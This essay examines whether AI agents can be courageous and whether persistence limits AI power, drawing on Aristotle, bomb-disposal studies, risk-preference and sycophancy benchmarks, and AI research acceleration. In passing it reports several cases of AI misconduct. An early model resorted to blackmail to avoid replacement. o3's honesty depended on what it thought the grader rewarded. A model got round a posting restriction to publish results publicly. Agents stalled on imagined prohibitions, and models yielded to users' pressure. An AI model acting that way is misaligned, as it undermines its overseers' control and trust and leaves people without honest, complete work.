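Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, places courage between cowardice and rashness. The brave person feels fear and confidence to the right degree, and faces danger because it is noble to do so or shameful not to. Someone who dies to escape poverty is not brave on this view, because he is running away from something. Aristotle also describes five kinds of people who look brave but are not, strictly speaking:

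- citizens who stand firm to win honours or avoid punishment
- professional soldiers who know from experience that the danger is small
- people whose anger carries them forward
- optimists who have won before and expect to win again
- people who do not know that they are in danger

In *Implicit theories of courage* (2007), Rate, Clarke and colleagues studied what people today mean by courage. According to Dean's *What is Courage?*, half of one sample came from the US Air Force Academy and half from Yale, and the two groups saw courage in the same way. Ashton reports in *Professional courage* (2017) that Rate's team described a courageous act as one that is intentional, follows deliberation, carries a substantial and objective risk to the actor, aims mainly at a worthy end, and happens "despite, perhaps," the emotion of fear.

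### Fearlessness in bomb disposal

The psychologist Stanley Rachman considered fear essential to courage. *Development of Courage in Military Personnel* (Rachman, 1982) reports on British Army bomb-disposal operators in Northern Ireland, who dealt with 31,273 incidents between 1969 and September 1981. Seventeen of them died. Rachman treated fear as three things that do not always occur together: what a person does, what she says she feels, and how her body reacts. In his view, someone who carries on despite feeling afraid and reacting physically is courageous, while someone who carries on without either is fearless.

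During one set of tours, seven operators reported no fear at any time and four reported high levels of fear. Almost all the operators did their work well, including those four, whom Rachman singled out as courageous.

Having a gallantry award did not show that an operator was courageous in this sense. In a laboratory stress test, decorated operators performed as well as equally experienced colleagues without awards and described similar feelings, but their heart rates were lower during the hardest parts. Rachman concluded that these "courageous actors" were, strictly speaking, fearless.

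Training also replaces courage with fearlessness. A special course gave novices about 80% of the confidence of experienced bomb-disposal operators, and dealing with a first real bomb closed most of the remaining gap. Hoaxes and false alarms did not raise their confidence. Rachman describes the same change in parachutists, who need courage only until they are used to jumping.

### The conditions applied to an AI system

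Suppose the AI bookkeeper has found the false expense claims and read the manager's warning that he will replace any software that makes trouble. It can meet the condition of deliberate action, at least in its behaviour, by writing down the threat, setting out the reasons for and against reporting, and then sending the report. Written reasoning can misstate what produced a decision, but so can people's accounts of their own motives.

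It is harder to say what, if anything, the agent stands to lose, because the answer depends on whether "the agent" means the session, the model's parameters, or the character that the model presents in every session. The manager can end the session, but every session ends, and the developer goes on using the same parameters to serve other customers. Retraining is a more serious loss because it changes the parameters and could leave a system with different goals. Bostrom argues that an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence, and by the same argument it has a reason to avoid retraining. A user's disapproval usually doesn't change the model unless the developer later trains on the conversation.

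The agent would also have to represent the loss as its own. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. Nine models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and various guaranteed amounts. The *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that a model treats as equal to the gamble, and a lower figure means more caution. A model that compares averages would score about 9.5 rather than 10, because the guaranteed amounts rose in steps. The table shows the certainty equivalents for four of the models when the tokens went to the model itself, to a person, or to another AI.

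| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Opus 5 was more careful with its own tokens than with another AI's. Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick were less careful with their own, and GPT-5.6 Sol treated all three alike.

The researchers then told the models that the tokens would decide how many extra processor cores the recipient got, or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpfulness. Steering is more like retraining than extra cores are. Opus 5 became more cautious in both cases, and more so for steering. But it also became more cautious when the recipient was another AI, so its caution does not necessarily reflect having something at stake itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour did not change.

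Another scenario offered Opus 5 either a fixed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 chose the fixed 14 and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that is true, accepting less independence is no loss to it and so takes no courage.

Anthropic's tests provide stronger evidence that a threat to a model can change its behavior. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it learned that it was about to be replaced. The model may have been defending itself or playing a threatened machine, a common character in its training text.

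The requirement that courage serve a worthy end applies to the agent's motive as well as the outcome. Exposing theft is worthwhile whoever does it, but an agent might report the manager only because it expects a grader to approve. The late version of OpenAI's o3 usually kept its promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In this respect it resembles Aristotle's citizen who stands firm to win honours.

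A functional analogue of fear would have to register a threat to the agent and push it towards silence. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 meet only part of this description. The "afraid" vector responded to a danger to the user, and strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to act badly rather than hold back. The experiments did not test whether any internal state discourages a model from doing something worthwhile because the model would suffer for it.

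### Whether a fearless system needs courage

If courage means acting in spite of fear, as Rachman thought, a system without fear cannot be brave. Nicias would also deny courage to a system that didn't understand the danger. An agent that had read the manager's threat and reported him anyway would have a stronger claim to courage on Nicias's account, because it would know the danger. The three-part definition that Rate later adopted leaves fear out, so on that view the agent's lack of fear does not matter, and the open question is whether the agent risks anything.

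One could reply that a system without fear doesn't need courage to be powerful. Courage helps people act when fear would otherwise stop them, and the fearless operators dealt with bombs as well as the frightened ones did. AISafety.info's argument would then rest on a weaker assumption than the one it states. Training would not have to produce courage, as long as it did not produce fear or anything with the same effect.

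I would be wrong, though, to assume that nothing holds a fearless system back.

Training can make an AI system hesitate in ways that look timid, even without any fear. In *OptionWorld*, agents often waited or stopped because they assumed, without evidence, that they weren't allowed to act. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose.

Fear also helps people notice danger and give it the right weight. Aristotle says that someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or the sea, would be mad or insensitive to pain. A system without fear needs another way to judge danger, especially because its mistakes usually harm someone else. A fearless bomb-disposal operator may die if he makes a mistake, but an AI agent that loses a client's savings loses nothing of its own.

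### Courage and the appetite for risk

An agent that takes big risks may look brave, but willingness to gamble is a different trait. Suppose a woman with 100 dollars can stake 90 of them on a 10% chance of getting back 20 times her stake. If she loses, she has 10 dollars left, and if she wins, she has 1,810. On average she would end up with

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,810 = 190 dollars.

She might still sensibly decline. Economists often assume that the value of money to a person rises with its logarithm, so that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. The bet is then worth

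0.9 × ln 10 + 0.1 × ln 1,810 = 2.82,

while keeping her 100 dollars is worth ln 100, or 4.61. To her, the bet is as good as having about 17 dollars for certain. She doesn't object to gambling as such. At the same odds she would happily stake 5 dollars, because that bet is worth 4.63.

Fear plays no part in this calculation, and declining does not make her a coward. The same woman might run into a burning house to save a neighbour's child. Her attitude to risk helps determine which dangers she thinks are worth facing, and courage determines whether she faces them when she is afraid. A man who stakes the 90 dollars for fun has a large appetite for risk, but he has no worthy goal and may feel no fear.

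Training can produce either attitude to the bet, depending on the score. If the score is the agent's final wealth in dollars, attempts that accept the bet average 190 and attempts that decline it score 100, so training favours accepting, even though nine in ten attempts that accept end with 10 dollars. If the score is the logarithm of final wealth, the same procedure favours declining.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set a model's attitude more directly. They described the value of an investment as

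V = μ − βR,

where μ is its expected return, *R* measures its risk, and β is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. They chose a value of β, worked out the odds with which an investor of that kind would pick one investment over another, and trained a small Llama 3.1 model to match those odds. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models showed values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on choices they had not seen in training.

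### Risk preferences measured in models

Before any such training, all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse, though their values of β varied almost fourfold. The models had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning, and several, such as GPT-4o, were already old. In an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that both models they tested were more risk-averse than the human participants.

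Many newer models are close to risk-neutral on simple gambles. In the gamble for 20 tokens, Mikaelson and colleagues measured certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the average. Older models also came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the options together, both of which make the calculation easier.

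Higher stakes made all three models more cautious. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the amount that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up for certainty rose from about 5% of that value to about 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol started risk-neutral and reached about 8%. A company that tested one of these models with a small sum would therefore underestimate its caution with a large one.

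Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. When it chose between two funds for teachers' pensions, it noted that the riskier fund had the higher average return but picked the safer one because a shortfall would hurt retirees who could not recover from it. A person who made that choice would seem prudent rather than afraid.

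An agent may choose cautiously because it sees a lot of danger or because it strongly dislikes risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates the two by relating a model's decisions to the level of risk it perceives, and finds that some models have stable risk attitudes. Judging whether an agent is courageous requires the same separation, since an agent that doesn't notice a threat isn't showing courage by acting. But choices between gambles may be weak evidence of what an agent will do at work. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether their results predict that a model will break rules or cheat.

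### Candour under pressure

Candour is the nearest thing to courage that researchers have measured in AI systems. An article on the University of Pennsylvania's Authentic Happiness site describes moral courage as doing what one believes is right despite fear of the consequences, such as losing a job, friends or status. A model that sticks to a correct answer when a user insists the answer is wrong behaves as a person with moral courage would. Giving in, or praising a bad plan to please the user, is called *sycophancy*.

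In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in eight models and asked them 200 questions. After the model's first answer, a scripted user sent three increasingly direct messages pressing it to give a wrong answer or endorse a position. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's position by the end, excluding conversations in which they had agreed from the start.

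| What the user pressed for | Adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes many clues to refute | 29.7% |
| Approval of a personal choice | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve. Only giving in on a solvable puzzle resembles cowardice, because a model that can't solve the puzzle is more like a student who trusts a confident classmate.

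When the researchers reran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, neither gave in on any of the hard puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 had previously given in on 19.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Luna on 12.5%. This favours AISafety.info's side of the argument, because better problem solving was enough to fix what looked like a lack of nerve.

Higher effort had much less effect where there was no answer to check. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 5's approval of personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's barely changed, from 91.0% to 89.6%. Approval isn't always flattery, since some of the choices may have been reasonable and people are entitled to make them. But in 53 of the 303 conversations where a model offered the user crisis resources, it also endorsed the choice.

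The models responded to pressure differently from how a frightened person might. Plain repetition led them to concede in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than emotional appeals (13.2%) or fallacious arguments (12.9%). Of the models' final concessions, 84% first appeared after the first push. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle both images and text, also found that simply stating the wrong answer worked better than citing an authority or other people's opinions. These patterns suggest that models treat a user's disagreement as evidence, or that they have learned to agree, as Soubki and colleagues' small model did when deference was correlated with reward.

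Models seem to give in to pressure more easily when they work as agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?", which adds no information about the task, changed 4% to 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models changed 15% to 34% of their answers. OpenAI's o3 changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 18% of trials.

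Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have, asks for the opposite behaviour. It says that "sometimes being honest requires courage", and asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, to tell people things they may not want to hear, and to avoid even white lies. It calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to placate someone or avoid controversy. However, it asks Claude to keep its own opinions to itself by default on contested political questions such as abortion, so Anthropic does not consider silence on those questions a failure of candour.

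OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the February 2025 version, as quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" and could politely push back when a request went against the user's interests. The Decoder reported that this version also warned against acting like a sponge that "doles out praise". OpenAI has since revised the document, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. Such documents state an aim, and Yang and colleagues' results for personal choices show how far some models were from meeting it in 2026.

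### Artificial virtue

A model that never flattered anyone might still lack the virtue of courage. Aristotle held that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm and lasting character. A model could meet the first condition on most accounts of belief. The o3 results are evidence that o3 does not meet the other two, because its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

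Some philosophers think that machines could acquire virtues. Aristotle held that people become brave by practising brave acts, and in *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen pointed out that neural networks learn from examples in a similar way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the company wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and cares more about how Claude behaves in real situations than about its skill at moral theory.

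Robert Sparrow argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it, so engineers could at best build a shallow imitation of ethics. His argument is especially plausible for courage. When a bookkeeper who has risked her job by speaking up tells a colleague to do the same, her words carry weight because she took that risk. An AI system could give the same advice, but it can't have taken a similar risk unless it has something to lose.

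A defender of artificial virtue could answer that Sparrow's objection applies only to existing systems. A system that lasted for years, remembered its past, and had projects that others could destroy would have something to lose. Developers would have to decide whether they wanted it to be brave, since it might also be brave in resisting them. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse a task openly, as a conscientious objector would, but puts safety above Claude's ethical judgement because Anthropic's attempt to give it good values may have failed.

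## Limits on achievement that lie outside the mind

An AI bookkeeper might trace a missing 412 dollars and report the manager responsible without hesitating, but it couldn't dismiss him, because only the owner has that authority. Critics of forecasts about very powerful AI argue more generally that achievement also depends on money, authority, trust, data, luck and the time that experiments take, none of which a mental trait can supply. If these are the limiting factors, AI could stay weak however much determination and courage training produced.

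### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that people today are limited more by their surroundings than by their brains. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and met few problems that needed her gifts, and Chollet thinks people today are in a milder version of the same position. He also argued against an *intelligence explosion*, a hypothetical process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't get more goods out of the other machines.

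His main evidence is that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. But these men are best known for mathematics and physics, where a person can achieve a lot with little money or authority, so they are weaker evidence about business or politics.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that all human brains are nearly alike, so the small differences between them can't show what a very different mind could do. For example, even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but this doesn't prove that no human could.

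Chollet also expects that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. The example supports his point more strongly for civilisation as a whole than for a single agent, because millions of farmers, traders and inventors took centuries to find those ways round.

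AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, and within three days it was far stronger than any human. It could learn this quickly because a computer can simulate Go completely, each practice game takes little computing time, and the rules determine who has won. Clinical trials and elections happen outside the computer, so an agent can't run millions of them in three days.

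### How much faster thinking can speed up research

Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast but can run experiments only on computers. He guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast.

A formula that engineers use for computers, *Amdahl's law*, shows what that guess assumes. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and becomes *k* times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

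speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

| Share of time spent thinking (*f*) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 47.7 |

Yudkowsky's factor of 50 requires thinking to take up about 98% of researchers' time. If they spend half their time waiting for experiments, thinking faster can at most double their speed. Even a doubling would contradict Chollet, because faster thinking would make no difference if brains were not a bottleneck at all.

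The formula treats waiting time as fixed, but Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. Smaller experiments work for some questions, but a trial that has to record how many patients are alive after five years takes five years no matter who designs it.

### Money, authority and trust

Other people control many of the resources that an ambitious agent needs. The LessWrong essay that describes power as only partly transferable compares these resources to locks. A billionaire can move her money because the bank set up its systems to accept her password and signature. Someone much cleverer who lacks them has to break in or persuade her. The essay calls the billionaire's kind of power "keyholder" power, and likens intelligence to the ability to gain access that nobody meant to give.

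An obvious reply is that people get money, authority and trust by thinking and persisting. A trader can turn a small sum into a large one, and a junior official can win promotion. This is true, but the essay points out that power tends to grow in proportion to the power one already has. For money, that is compound growth:

P(t) = P₀ × (1 + r)ᵗ,

where *P₀* is the starting sum, *r* the yearly return and *t* the number of years. Intelligence and persistence can raise *r*, but they don't change *P₀*. An investor who starts with 1,000 dollars and earns 20% a year takes about 103 years to catch up with one who starts with a billion and earns 5%. If she doubles her money every year, she still needs about 21 years.

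Lack of money may limit an AI system less than it limits most people. A person with no savings has to find a backer, but developers build AI systems in order to use them, and the company that runs one can give it a large budget on its first day.

Authority is harder to obtain by effort alone. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its long-running model, told to post its results only to an internal channel, spent an hour finding a way to publish them on a public website instead. The model's persistence gained it access that nobody had granted, and other people used its results before OpenAI withdrew them. But OpenAI still controlled whether the model ran, and after this and other incidents it paused the model's use inside the company.

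Trust usually depends on a record, which takes time to build. A bookkeeper may need ten years to earn the right to sign the accounts alone. Ten thousand copies of one AI model could gain far more experience in a month, which might shorten the wait. But the copies would also share their faults, so an owner who learned that one had hidden a loss would have grounds to distrust them all.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on limits of this kind. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and think people can keep deciding how much power to hand over. They also expect adoption to be slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. This is a good reason to doubt that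 a capable system will transform hospitals or courts within a year of its release. It is a weaker reason to think AI systems will remain without power, because an organisation that fears losing to a competitor may hand over authority sooner than it would like.

Luck differs from the other resources because repetition reduces its importance. An agent that can make many independent attempts at a proof needs only one to succeed, as with the 30 attempts in the earlier calculation. It can't retry a court case or a company's only launch.

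### The unit distance problem

The *unit distance problem* asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found a better arrangement, a rescaled grid with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent shrinks towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

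OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Almost nothing outside the mind limited work on the problem. It required no laboratory and no one's permission. The construction relies on ideas from algebraic number theory that specialists already knew, and outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Money was needed mainly for computing.

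Ability clearly mattered, since the model had to connect a question about points on a plane with a distant branch of mathematics. But some people also had the necessary knowledge. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few of them seriously tried to refute it. One who did look for a counterexample had thought of the kind of construction that eventually worked, but found it daunting and thought it would probably waste his time. Another believes a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample quite quickly, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a team.

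This fits Shenhav and his co-authors' account of effort. To a mathematician, success looked unlikely and the attempt would have taken months, so its expected value was low. The objectors are therefore partly right about people in this case, because one of the things in short supply was the willingness to keep working on an unpromising idea. The model, which was the long-running one that OpenAI described in July, did keep working, and it spent most of its reasoning trying to build a counterexample. How much of the success came from persistence rather than skill is unclear without a comparison between equally skilled models that stop at different points.

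People decided that the model should attempt the problem, though it kept itself going during the attempt. OpenAI's researchers gave it a collection of Erdős's problems and supplied the computing power. They had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a harness to guide its search for a proof, and nobody intervened once it had the problem. OpenAI's announcement also singles out one success from the collection, so it doesn't show how often the same persistence failed.

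### Paid freelance projects

Freelance work depends more on other people. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the original paper scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

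Each agent starts with a written brief and the accompanying files, so the outside resources are much the same for every model. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months must therefore come mostly from the models and their harnesses, which means the limiting factor on these projects was inside the agents.

The score doesn't show whether the agents lacked ability or persistence. Mazeika and colleagues found that many early failures involved incomplete work or broken files. An agent that delivers half an animation may be unable to make the rest, or may have stopped too soon. Distinguishing between these explanations would take an experiment like PushBench.

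The index also covers only work that a freelancer has already been hired to do. In an open market, freelancers have to find clients, agree on prices and persuade strangers to trust them, and a newcomer with no reviews may lose work to someone established but less skilled. Claude Fable 5.2's score is no evidence that it could do any of this. The score also doesn't mean that a client could safely hand over 41% of her projects. She would still have to find out which results were good enough, and there is no automatic test for that with a film or an architectural drawing.

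Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in research. Better agents could worsen it by producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

As for resolve, the client had already decided what she wanted and how good it had to be, and Anthropic chose the effort setting.

### AI research inside the companies

AI research combines cheap, checkable steps with expensive experiments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

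AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. But staff handed only 11.9% of code changes over to an agent completely in September, up from 7.5% in April, so a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of them. If the fully delegated share kept growing by the same factor every five months, it would pass 50% in early 2028, though two measurements are weak evidence of a trend.

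The 88% could reflect a lack of ability, a lack of persistence or a rule about who may change the code. Company rules probably don't explain all of it. People review every change before release, including those an agent made alone, so the need for approval can't by itself account for the difference between the two groups. A lack of ability seems to have been a large part of it, since Argon solved only about half the tasks in one internal test. Staff were also still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

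Computing power was another limit. Argon performed better than Google DeepMind's earlier trend predicted, and the company attributed this to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

Other evidence points to faster change. Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI systems that help develop their successors have sped up the company's work, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

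If AI were responsible for all of a doubling in speed, Amdahl's law implies that the work AI had not sped up took at most half of the researchers' time beforehand. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic did not publish the detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. Google DeepMind's finding also rests on limited evidence, including a survey of 12 senior staff. The limits may simply differ between the two companies.

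OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) shows how uneven the agents' abilities are. From March to October, their estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Monitoring requires little except vigilance, which is easy for a system that doesn't tire.

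That vigilance costs money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. A laboratory that can't afford this can't buy as much persistence, even with access to the same model.

OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team's output were proportional to its computing power, the first answer would mean that agents multiplied output by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The same calculation for staff gives 1/0.6, or about 1.7. These are guesses, and output is unlikely to be exactly proportional to either. Still, the trade would make no sense in a strict minimum model with computing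 power as the scarcest input, because agents would add nothing and losing computers would greatly reduce output. The researchers' answers are closer to the product model, in which better agents can partly make up for fewer computers or colleagues.

### Who decides what to work on

iXBT's account of the survey, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's staff mostly credited people with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training said that people came up with all the core ideas and models helped carry them out. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one recalled that the agent had suggested important ones.

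Directing research involves some of what we call determination in a person. A researcher who decides to spend another month on an idea after a failed experiment is persisting, even if agents write all the code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents still struggled with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. In such a team, agents persist within individual tasks and rely on a person to keep the project going from one task to the next.

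Part of this division of labour reflects differences in ability and could change quickly. One pretraining specialist at OpenAI believed they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

The rest depends on who has authority. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the earlier of the company's two reports with that title, stated that people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Excellent judgement alone would not give an agent those powers. OpenAI would have to grant them or fail to stop the agent from taking them.
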